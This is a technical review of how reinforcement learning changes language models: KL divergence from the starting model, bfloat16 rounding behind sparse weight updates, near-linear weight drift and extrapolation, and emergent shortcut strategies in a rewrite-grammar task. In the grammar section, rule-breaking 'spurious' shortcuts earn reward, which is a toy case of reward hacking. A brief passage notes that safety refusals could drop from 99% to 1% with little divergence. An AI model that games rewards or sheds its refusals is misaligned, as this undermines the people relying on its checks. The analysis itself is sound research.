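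On-policy training is biased toward solutions close to the starting model, but it does not always find the closest one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such bias. If the example answers all use a method that the starting model uses once in 100,000 responses, a model that learns to always use that method will have a KL divergence of at least 11.5 nats from the starting model.

SFT on the starting model's own correct answers is harder for this theory to explain. These answers are samples from the policy closest to the starting model among those that always answer correctly, yet the models in the table forgot up to 35 points and had a KL of up to 896 nats. Cutting wrong answers from 90% of responses to 1%, without changing how either correct or wrong answers are worded, would give a KL(π₀‖πₜ) of only 3.8 nats. Training for two passes on a few answers per prompt must therefore have changed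 much more than the share of wrong answers, perhaps because the models memorized particular texts.

In the image experiment, each answer was one of ten labels, so training could reproduce the intended distribution more easily. SFT on the correct distribution closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting there than RL did.

### KL during training

The selection model predicts that KL(πₜ‖π₀) grows quadratically at first and then levels off near −ln p0. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew approximately quadratically with the number of steps when they trained GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion parameters using PPO without a KL penalty. They trained against a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer, and used a larger reward model in place of people so that they could measure the true objective.

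Quadratic growth in KL is only weak evidence for selection. Near the starting point, KL is proportional to the square of the change in the policy, so any steady drift in one direction produces a quadratic curve. If the policy changed in random directions instead, KL would grow linearly.

A ceiling should appear only if many responses share the highest possible reward. A learned reward is a graded score, so there is usually some rarer response that scores higher. If the scores of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the replicator equation gives

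$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\sigma^2t^2,\qquad \bar r(t)-\bar r(0)=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

and KL never levels off. Gao and colleagues did find that the learned reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL.

Comparing PPO with best-of-n sampling gives evidence against pure selection. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Pure selection, as described by the replicator equation, reaches any given average reward with the smallest possible KL, so best-of-n could not need less. But Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Much of PPO's KL must therefore come from changes that selection doesn't require, and they point out that changes unrelated to the reward also increase KL.

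Adding a KL penalty to the replicator equation makes training follow the same path but stop earlier. This matches what Gao and colleagues found for the larger reward model's score, which depended only on the run's KL from the starting model. But runs with a penalty scored higher at the same KL on the reward used for training. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* reports the same advantage in math training. The penalty apparently removes some of the change that doesn't increase reward.

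RLVR is a better setting for testing whether KL reaches a ceiling because its highest reward is fixed. If a model initially solves a prompt 30% of the time, the predicted ceiling is −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.2 nats per response. To test this, researchers would train without a KL penalty and log KL on a fixed set of prompts until accuracy stopped rising. The recent studies plot reward or forgetting against KL, so they don't show how KL changes from step to step.

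The GRPO runs on Countdown suggest that measured KL would far exceed the predicted ceiling. KL(π₀‖πₜ) ended at 35 and 71 nats in these runs, despite a penalty, and a shift from wrong to correct answers accounts for only a few nats.

### How much a small KL allows

Suppose training moves one behavior from 1% to 99% of responses and changes nothing else. The KL is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 4.5\ \text{nats per response}$$

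A behavior can go from 1% to 99% of responses with a KL of about 4.5 nats, which is 0.0045 nats per token for responses of 1,000 tokens. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models in 48 ways, and most of the resulting models had a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token. Even at 0.02, a response of 1,000 tokens has a KL of 20 nats, enough for four independent behaviors to go from 1% to 99%. Going from 99% to 1% requires the same KL as going from 1% to 99%, so a model could go from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 1% with a KL well below 0.02 nats per token.

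A per-token average also hides where the changes are. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* found that KL was largest near the beginning of the response and then fell sharply. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on competition math. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that cannot exceed ln 2, was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other.

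In the next experiment, the starting model wrote the answers, but the RL-trained model chose the next token wherever the two differed strongly. For the version with fewer changes, replacing about 38 tokens per response, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the RL-trained model. When the starting model instead replaced 29 tokens in the RL-trained model's answers, accuracy fell to about 8%.

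At positions with large differences, the RL-trained model's most likely token was among the starting model's top three over 80% of the time in both versions. This looks like sharpening at the level of single tokens, but a response made of likely tokens can itself be very unlikely. If the starting model gave each of the 38 replacement tokens a 20% chance, it would choose all of them about 3 times in 10²⁷ attempts. The solution itself could be much more common, because many other wordings may lead to it.

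The KL of whole responses limits how rare a behavior can have been before training. Grouping responses by whether they show the behavior cannot increase KL, so the KL between the behavior's frequencies before and after training is at most KL(πₜ‖π₀) per response. This bound also holds when the frequencies and the KL are averaged over prompts. The table gives the lowest initial frequency compatible with each KL.

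| KL per response (nats) | KL per token over 1,000 tokens | Lowest p0 if the behavior ends at 50% | Lowest p0 if it ends at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.5% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.46% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 600 million |

If KL is 1 or 2 nats per response, any behavior that is common after training was already frequent enough to find in a modest sample from the starting model. That would be strong evidence for sharpening. At 20 nats, a behavior too rare to find by sampling could have become common, even though the KL per token looks small (0.02 nats in a 1,000-token response). Changes in wording alone can also produce a large KL, so a large KL is not evidence against sharpening.

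## Sparse weight changes and near-linear drift

Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's behavior while leaving most of its stored weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models with their starting models and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were identical. Later work traced much of this sparsity to rounding. Other researchers tracked individual weights across checkpoints and found that most change almost linearly. Steady selection also makes the log-ratios of behavior frequencies change linearly, but many other processes produce linear change too.

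### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as changed if its values before and after training differed by more than 0.00001. They examined ten models and seven training methods. Some of the methods, such as DPO, learn from fixed pairs of responses. PRIME samples new rollouts and also scores intermediate steps.

| Trained model | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
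| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |

SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

A similar share of the weights changed in nearly every weight matrix, except in the normalization layers, where almost nothing changed. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and the matrices of weight changes had almost full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

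Separate runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights. With two random seeds, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The overlap stayed above chance when the researchers varied the data and the algorithm as well.

A KL penalty and gradient clipping hardly affected sparsity, which was 69.8% with them and 68.8% without. The training text made a much larger difference. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on text it was already likely to write.

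### How rounding hides small changes

Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between one power of two and the next, bfloat16 has only 128 evenly spaced values, so the gaps are wider for larger weights. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, where the gap is 2⁻⁶/128 ≈ 0.000122.

If a weight starts at one of these values, a change smaller than half the gap to the next value rounds back to it. Half the gap is always between |w|/512 and |w|/256. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses |w|/256 as a rule of thumb for the smallest visible change. By that rule, a weight of 0.02 has to move by 0.000078, or about 78 steps of 10⁻⁶ in the same direction, before the change is visible. The exact half-gap at 0.02 is 0.000061, or about 61 steps.

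Steps this small are normal in RL. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so under ordinary conditions each step is at most about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with up to 7 billion parameters using GRPO and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99% of the weights had the same bfloat16 value after a step as before it, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. Depending on the model, 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for a single step of 3 × 10⁻⁶ to pass the |w|/256 threshold.

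The hidden changes add up until the rounded value changes, because training software normally keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with far smaller gaps between values. The optimizer updates this copy, and the software rounds it to bfloat16 for the model's next computation. A weight of 0.02 that moves steadily by 10⁻⁶ per step reaches a new rounded value once every 122 steps, so its chance of changing visibly at any given step is about 0.8%.

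Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same updates in four formats while training a model with 30 billion parameters using GRPO.

| Number format | Weights that change per step |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

Nearly every weight changes at every step, and the number format determines how much of that change is visible. More than 94% of weight tensors had at least one visible change per step.

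### Counts that match the number format

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a weight as changed only if its bfloat16 value differs after training. By this count, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The lowest RL figures, 36% and 38%, are for two releases from ProRL, a project with unusually long training runs.

A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 misses some changes to small weights, because neighboring bfloat16 values below about 0.002 are less than 0.00001 apart. Using this tolerance, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77.4% of the weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, while Zhu and colleagues report 53.8% for the same model. The tolerance may not explain the whole difference. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a related model, only 5% of the weights are smaller than 0.0016. If DeepScaleR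 is similar, missed changes to small weights would account for only about 6 of the 24 percentage points. The two groups may also have treated the number format of the released files differently.

Update sparsity also depends on when researchers measure it. *Sparsity Curse* follows two models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, through PPO training and finds that the share of unchanged weights gradually declines while accuracy fluctuates. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same decline in a PRIME run, where the share leveled off at around 80%. A sparsity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of training steps.

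The decline is slower than the number of changes per step would suggest. If each step visibly changed a random 0.6% of the weights, 91% of them would have changed at least once after 400 steps. But many of the same weights change repeatedly. By the tenth step in Hu and colleagues' run, 72% to 77% of the weights that changed had changed before, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Rounding could explain this, since small weights have narrow gaps to cross, and a weight close to a rounding boundary can cross it back and forth many times.

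DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 8,000 steps. If a weight of 0.02 moved by 10⁻⁶ in the same direction at every step, it would travel 0.008, or about 65 gaps. If each step went up or down at random, the weight would typically end up 0.00009 away, less than one gap. Since 86% of the model's weights showed no change, most steps must have been much smaller than 10⁻⁶ or canceled each other out.

### What remains of the subnetwork

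Nearly all weights change during RL training, mostly by amounts too small to show in bfloat16. This undermines the idea that RL trains only a small part of the network. Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues, in their work on forgetting, found that it also mostly disappeared when they used float32, which did not improve performance.

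In published models, RL tends to leave more weights unchanged than SFT does, but part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which is usually lower in RL. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The two groups also overlap. *Sparsity Curse* lists an SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with only 47%.

Rounding could also produce some of the overlap between runs, because runs that start from the same model have the same small weights. Suppose each weight in the smaller half has a 66% chance of changing visibly in a run, and each weight in the larger half has a 7% chance. About 37% of the weights would then change visibly in any one run. Two independent runs would share about 60% of their changed weights, which matches the overlap Mukherjee and colleagues measured with different seeds.

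Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five RL runs from the same starting model and found that the visible changes form stripes along particular rows and columns of the weight matrices. The stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the stripes to the structure of the pretrained network, which steers updates away from the directions in which its weight matrices are strongest. Rounding does not easily explain the stripes unless some rows and columns have unusually small weights. Comparing only weights of similar size would show how much of the pattern remains.

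Two runs changing the same weights is weak evidence for a common subnetwork, because the runs change those weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* finds that the weight changes in pairs of RL models are nearly at right angles to each other in almost every layer. Merging two RL models also produced a model that performed worse than the two did on average, whereas merging two SFT models produced one that performed better.

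Mukherjee and colleagues tested the subnetwork idea more directly by repeating the training while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The retrained PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the original. This fits the rounding explanation too. If a weight's bfloat16 value never changes, updates to it don't affect the model's outputs, so freezing it should not hurt accuracy.

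The paper describes the two models as nearly identical because 90.5% of the weights matched for PRIME and 94% for DPO. However, the frozen weights match automatically. If the original runs left 77% and 81.4% of the weights unchanged, as in the published models, then about 40% of the trainable weights differed between the two models under PRIME and about a third under DPO. All weights matched at a looser tolerance of 0.0001, but for weights below about 0.016, that tolerance ignores a change from one representable value to the next. Comparing the trained model with its starting model at the same tolerance would show how meaningful this match is.

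The original finding holds for the stored model. After RL, a bfloat16 checkpoint usually shares more of its values with the starting model than it would after SFT. This overlap is useful for training systems, which have to send updated weights to the machines that generate rollouts. Hu and colleagues sent only the stored values that had changed, which reduced the data by a factor of 60 to 101 without altering the model.

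### Nearly straight paths

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied how weights move during training. For each weight that changed, they fitted a straight line to its values at successive checkpoints and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

They did the same for token probabilities. The starting model wrote 64 responses to each of a set of AIME24 problems. At every checkpoint, the researchers calculated the log-probability of each token in these responses, given the text before it. Because the responses stay the same, the curves show changes in the probabilities the model assigns rather than in the text it writes.

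The study covers 12 RL runs and, for comparison, one SFT run, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the RL runs, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 for weights and between 0.73 and 0.84 for tokens. The table gives the median for some of the runs. Its first five rows are for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Run | R² of weights | R² of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 | 0.83 |
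| GRPO, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GRPO, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| GRPO with a simpler optimizer (SGD) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| REINFORCE++, another RL algorithm | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GRPO on Qwen3-8B without prior SFT | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| SFT on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.43 | 0.34 |

These runs rule out several simple explanations for the straight paths. The paths stayed straight when the learning rate was ten times higher, although accuracy was worse. Even weights that changed by more than 5% had an average R² above 0.7. SGD without momentum gave similar values, so the result did not depend on Adam's smoothing of gradients. It also did not depend on an earlier stage of SFT.

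The comparison with SFT is less informative because the SFT run used a different model, different data and a learning rate of 10⁻³, a thousand times the usual rate in the RL runs. Any of these differences could have caused its low R².

The tokens whose probability changed most also tended to change most linearly. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, and "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely. Tokens within arithmetic calculations hardly changed. This agrees with the studies that count reasoning behaviors, where phrases for rechecking often become more common.

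### Noise and steady drift

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the training signal. All tokens in a response share one advantage, so training penalizes correct steps in failed solutions and rewards mistakes in successful ones. They argue that these errors cancel over many rollouts, while patterns common to many successful responses keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

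To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the sign of the training signal. Reversing it for individual tokens raised the median R² of the weights from 0.43 to 0.58, and reversing it for whole sequences raised R² to 0.57. With more noise, R² fell. Noise can thus make paths straighter, but R² stayed well below its values in the RL runs.

Their mathematical argument does not depend on noise. It starts from the average GRPO update and assumes that the weights stay close to their initial values. The update is then approximately

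$$g\approx\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v_R$$

where p is the share of correct responses and v_R is the average gradient of the log-probability of correct responses in the starting model. The direction v_R is fixed, so the weights follow a straight path. The speed changes by only a factor of four as accuracy rises from 20% to 80%.

The formula assumes that the gradient of each response's log-probability barely changes, which is doubtful over such a large rise in accuracy. If one logit controls the choice between correct and wrong responses, the gradient for correct ones is 1 − p, which falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The conclusion still holds in this simple case, because the logit's exact speed under idealized GRPO is √(p(1−p)), which stays between 0.4 and 0.5 throughout the rise.

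A simpler account is that steady drift adds up faster than random movement. Wang and colleagues found that single gradients have a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of change. If the correlation is 0.03 and all steps are equally long, then after N steps the drift has grown to 0.03N and the random part to about √N. The random part is larger for about the first 1,100 steps and hides the drift, but after that the drift is larger. The path can therefore become straight without noise being the cause.

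### One dominant direction

*Rank-1 dynamics* are a more specific regularity, in which one direction in each weight matrix accounts for most of the useful change. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of one another. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the gains in reasoning are concentrated in the first term, which changes linearly during training. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper found that the top directions account for over 99% of the improvement. Its method, AlphaRL, predicts later updates from early checkpoints, which speeds up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping most of the performance.

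This result is compatible with the finding that updates have nearly full rank, because rank counts every direction, however small its contribution. In a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, for example, random noise might change each weight by about ε, while a learned rank-1 pattern changes each by ε/10. The noise gives the update full rank and accounts for 99% of the total squared change. But the noise is spread over thousands of directions, so its largest singular value is only about 126ε, compared with 400ε for the learned pattern. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value would preserve the pattern and discard nearly all the noise.

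Low-dimensional paths can also arise by chance. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in its first few principal components, the directions along which its positions vary most. The same analysis of two image classifiers gave results that resembled a random walk with drift. The proof concerns a path over time, not the singular values of a single weight matrix, so it doesn't explain the rank-1 result. It does mean a plot of training checkpoints can look simple and smooth even if the underlying movement is random.

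### What a high R² means

An R² above 0.7 does not require a straight path. The following values are for a line fitted to many evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Path | R² |
|---|---|
| Slowing down, proportional to √t | 0.96 |
| Speeding up, proportional to t² | 0.94 |
| Log-probability of a behavior that grows logistically from 1% to 99% | 0.87 |
| Single jump halfway through training | 0.75 |
| Random walk without drift | about 0.44 on average |

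The last value comes from *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983), which found that it does not depend on the length of the walk. Nelson and Kang also warn that the usual statistical tests tend to indicate a trend where there is none. The weights in the SFT comparison had a median of 0.43, about what a random walk would give.

The median R² values in the RL runs are well above 0.44, so most of the fitted weights probably drift. But the drift need not be strong, because the typical R² is already roughly 0.8 when drift moves a weight 1.5 times as far by the end of training as random steps typically would.

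Rounding could also affect the R² values. If the checkpoints were in bfloat16, a weight that moved by one gap between representable values would appear as a single jump. A linear fit to a jump at a fraction a of the way through training has an R² of 3a(1 − a), which exceeds 0.7 only if a is between 37% and 63%. If jumps came at random times, about 26% of weights would exceed 0.7. In the RL runs, 70% to 82% did, so single jumps can't be the main explanation.

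Leaving out unchanged weights could raise R² further, because it excludes weights that wander back and forth within one rounding gap but keeps those that drift steadily enough to cross a boundary. Repeating the analysis on the float32 copy would remove both problems.

### Extrapolating a training run

Extrapolation is a better test than R² because a line fitted to a random walk doesn't predict where it will go next. Wang and colleagues took the weights at two checkpoints, t₀ and t₁, and continued the line between them:

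$$W_{t'}=W_{t_0}+\frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,(W_{t_1}-W_{t_0})$$

Moderate extrapolation improved accuracy on AIME24. When extrapolating from steps 0 and 300, accuracy was highest at a predicted step of around 900 and then declined, as errors in the estimated direction grew with distance.

To limit these errors, the researchers alternated between training and extrapolation. In one schedule, they repeatedly trained for 20 steps and then extended the resulting change by 100 steps without training. The model passed 38% accuracy on AIME24 after 180 real training steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary RL, which is the 6.1-fold speedup reported in the abstract. The nine cycles also included 900 extrapolated steps, for a total of 1,080, so each extrapolated step improved the model about as much as a real one.

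The speedup depends on the target. When alternating 100 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones, the model needed 900 real steps to reach 40%, while ordinary RL needed only 1.6 times as many. Across four benchmarks, average accuracy after 200 real steps was 43.8% with extrapolation and 42.1% without. After 1,200 steps, the gap was smaller, with averages of 46.8% and 45.9%. The best distance to extrapolate also varies by task, and finding it takes extra evaluations.

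Raising the learning rate works less well than extrapolation, and a tenfold increase lowered AIME24 accuracy from 42% to 32%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to amplified noise and argue that extrapolation avoids it by first finding a stable direction. However, adding 100 extrapolated steps to 20 real ones multiplies the total change from the real steps by six, including the noise. Extrapolation may instead work better because training still computes gradients between small steps, so each new cycle can correct errors in the last one.

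They also extrapolated the logits for the next token instead of the weights, which requires running both checkpoints. This raised average accuracy from 44.8% to 46.7%, compared with the standard RL model. In terms of probabilities, the extrapolated policy is

$$\pi_{t'}\propto\pi_{t_0}\left(\frac{\pi_{t_1}}{\pi_{t_0}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where α is the same ratio of time intervals as before. Tokens that became more likely between the two checkpoints become more likely still. That this improves accuracy suggests that later training largely continues changes that are already under way.

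### Linear drift and selection

Small, steady weight changes lead to the same formula as constant selection. If the weights move at a constant velocity v, the log-probability of a response y changes at a rate of approximately

$$s(y)=v\cdot\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_0(y)$$

As long as this rate stays constant, apart from a shared term that makes the probabilities sum to 1, the policy at step t is

$$\pi_t(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)t}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{s(y')t}}$$

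This is the solution of the replicator equation with s(y) in place of the reward. The formula would hold even if v were a random direction unrelated to the task, so straight lines are not evidence that RL selects behaviors by their reward. That evidence would have to come from the slopes. If RL does select by reward, correct responses to a prompt should gain log-probability faster than wrong ones, and responses with equal rewards should gain it at about the same rate. Wang and colleagues have 64 responses per problem, so they could check this on problems with both correct and wrong responses.

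Wang and colleagues found that weights stop moving linearly near entropy collapse, but they leave open which comes first. In a selection model, both happen because one behavior takes over. Advantages then approach zero, which slows the drift, and the log-probability of the winning behavior has to level off because it cannot exceed zero.

Wang and colleagues see the linear paths as support for the view that RL draws out abilities the starting model already has. Linearity suggests that training settles on a direction early, but the paths can be linear however rare a behavior is at the start. If the log-probability of a response rises by 0.02 nats per step, the response becomes about 500 million times more likely in 1,000 steps. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that rise averages only 0.00002 nats per token per step.

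Another limitation is that the starting model wrote all the responses on which the researchers measured token probabilities, so the data mostly lack behaviors that this model rarely or never showed. If the researchers used all 30 problems from AIME24, they had 1,920 responses. A behavior with an initial frequency of one in 10,000 would have had a 17% chance of appearing at least once, and a single example would barely affect the median R².

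Researchers could fill this gap by having the final model write a second set of responses and measuring their log-probability at every checkpoint. If steady selection made a behavior common, the log-probability of responses that show it should rise from the first steps, long before the behavior appears in the rollouts. If the model only acquired the behavior late in training, the log-probability should stay flat at first and then rise.

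## Sudden changes and new strategies

Some behaviors seem absent for hundreds of training steps and then become dominant within a few dozen. Researchers often call such jumps emergence or *phase transitions*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the latter term for qualitative shifts in a model's behavior or internal structure. Steady selection can also produce a jump on a plot, so a sudden rise alone does not show that training has created a new strategy.

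### When smooth growth looks sudden

If a behavior's log-odds rise by 0.05 per step, it goes from 10% to 90% in 4.39/0.05 ≈ 88 steps. A behavior that starts at one in 100,000 first spends 186 steps below 10%, so on a plot of 1,000 steps the curve looks flat, then jumps, then looks flat again.

The contrast is greater under the other two growth laws. The table gives the time a behavior spends below 10%, divided by the time it takes to go from 10% to 90%.

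| Initial frequency | Replicator equation | Idealized GRPO | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 5.4 | 38 |
| 0.001% | 2.1 | 59 | 3,800 |

The choice of metric can also create a jump in the measured score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because researchers measure them with all-or-nothing scores. The probability of the correct tokens often improves smoothly over the same range of model sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model may also learn several parts of a skill gradually and then combine them into a new mechanism, so a sharp rise in score can reflect a real change in the model, a threshold in the metric, or both.

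Some jumps remain even with a continuous metric. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds sharp rises in the probability of the correct token and links them to the network learning particular attention patterns. That evidence comes from pretraining, where the model learns from text instead of its own rollouts.

### A strategy made of ten steps

A strategy with several steps can spread much faster than any one of its steps. If a solution needs ten independent steps, raising each step's success rate from 50% to 90% raises the whole solution's success rate from 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1% to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. The log-odds of each step rise by 2.2, while the log-odds of the solution rise by 6.3. If the log-odds of each step rise by 0.05 per training step, this takes 44 training steps. A single-step behavior whose log-odds rose at the same rate would take 126 training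 steps to go from 0.1% to 35%.

The reward gap for each step also grows as the model improves. A correct step leads to a reward only if the other nine are correct too, so the gap is s⁹, where s is the success rate of each step. The gap is 0.2% at s = 0.5 and 39% at s = 0.9. Progress on any step therefore makes the other steps easier to learn.

The plain gradient shows how much this matters. Let one logit control a step that the solution uses L times, so the solution has frequency P = s^L. Its growth rate is then

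$$\frac{d\ln P}{dt}=L^2(1-s)^2\,P$$

For a rare behavior that has its own logit and no parts, the rate is only about P. With L = 10 and s = 0.5, the solution starts to spread 25 times as fast as such a behavior with the same initial frequency. If the ten steps are all different and each has its own logit, the solution starts to spread 2.5 times as fast as that behavior. To predict the onset of a behavior with a measured initial frequency of 0.1%, researchers therefore also need to know whether it has parts that the model can learn separately.

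### What would count as a departure

One way to detect a departure from steady selection is a *bend test*, in which researchers look for a lasting bend in the log-odds curve that a changed reward gap doesn't explain. They first have to rule out GRPO, plain gradient ascent and detection errors, which all make the curve steepest when the behavior's frequency is near 50%. To correct for a changing reward gap, they can plot the log-odds against the running total of the measured gap instead of the step number. Under the replicator equation, this plot is a straight line even when the gap changes.

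In a *speed test*, researchers check whether a behavior spread faster than its initial frequency allows. If the behavior appears in none of n independent responses from the starting model, its initial frequency is probably below 3/n. If its log-odds never rise by more than a per step, reaching 50% takes at least

$$\frac{\ln(n/3)}{a}$$

steps. With no examples in 30,000 responses and a maximum slope of 0.05, the behavior can't reach 50% before step 184. If it got there by step 100, selection with that slope could not be the explanation. A late rise never fails this test, because the initial frequency could be far below the bound.

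The results of both tests depend on what researchers treat as a type of behavior. If they treat the ten-step solution as a single behavior, it can fail both tests even if ordinary selection explains the growth of each step.

### New strategies in a rewrite grammar

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can check every step of a solution. The task has 20 symbols and a set of rules that each replace a symbol with a string of two to six symbols. Applying a rule is an expansion, and undoing it is a contraction. For example, if a rule replaces b with "dff", then "dff" contracts to b. No two rules produce the same string, so each of these strings contracts to only one symbol.

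The researchers pretrained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. They then used GRPO with groups of four to train it to contract a long string back to the symbol it came from. A response earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and ended with the right symbol. The steps in between did not have to follow the rules, so invalid shortcuts could also earn the reward.

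Responses could have at most 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution made of single contractions fits within this limit. At difficulty 2 it is one contraction too long, at difficulty 3 two contractions too long, and so on up to difficulty 5. Training used difficulties 1 to 3, with 60% of problems at difficulty 1. On harder problems, the model needed shortcuts, which the researchers sorted into three types:

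- A **macro contraction** merges a sequence of contractions into one step. If "ae" contracts to c and "bc" contracts to a, the model can go directly from "bae" to a.
- A **parallel contraction** does independent contractions at once, such as turning "dffae" into "bc".
- A **spurious contraction** is any other shortcut, and breaks the rules.

The pretraining data contained no macro or parallel contractions. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

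Early in RL, successful responses consisted mostly of single contractions. Macros started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and overtook single contractions around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The number of newly discovered macro rules peaked around iteration 10,000, and by the end most macros in the responses had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

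Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful responses. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then leveled off. It produced many shortcuts, but most were spurious. GRPO produced fewer spurious shortcuts and more valid ones, so the researchers attribute its advantage to better selection among shortcuts rather than more exploration.

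### Weak ingredients or finished strategies

Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that RL compressed weak ingredients from pretraining into new procedures, and did not simply raise the frequency of a finished strategy. They tested this by changing ρ, the weight given to contractions in the pretraining data. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, all with equal base weights, the next step is a contraction 25% of the time with ρ = 1 and 57% of the time with ρ = 4.

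A higher ρ makes contractions more common and more likely to follow one another. Macro and parallel contractions never reliably became established during RL when ρ was low, but they appeared earlier and became more common when it was higher. A control dataset with about as many contractions as ρ = 2, but fewer in a row, was used to test whether their number or their order mattered. A model pretrained on it developed about as few shortcuts as one with ρ = 1. The model therefore needed to see sequences of contractions in pretraining.

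One reply is that RL also selected macros that the pretrained model already produced by chance. A model that has often seen two contractions in a row may be more likely to skip the string between them, which produces a macro. Changing ρ would then change the initial frequency of macros. With groups as small as four, macros that start a tenth as common take roughly ten times as long to spread, so they may never become common within a run. Counting macros in each pretrained model before RL would test this explanation. If it is right, the control model should start with about as few macros as the model with ρ = 1.

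The paper's own analysis of GRPO also describes selection. If n of G responses succeed, and a shortcut appears in k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures, GRPO changes its frequency in the direction of

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

A shortcut spreads if it is more common in successes than in failures, or equivalently, if responses that use it earn above-average reward. The paper uses this condition to explain why GRPO suppresses spurious shortcuts that rejection fine-tuning copies. But rejection fine-tuning, which imitates the successes, can also make a shortcut less common. If the shortcut appears in one of two successes and both failures, imitation moves its frequency from 75% toward 50%. According to the paper, the two methods push in the same direction when samples are unlimited and steps are small, so the difference must come from small samples and repeated imitation.

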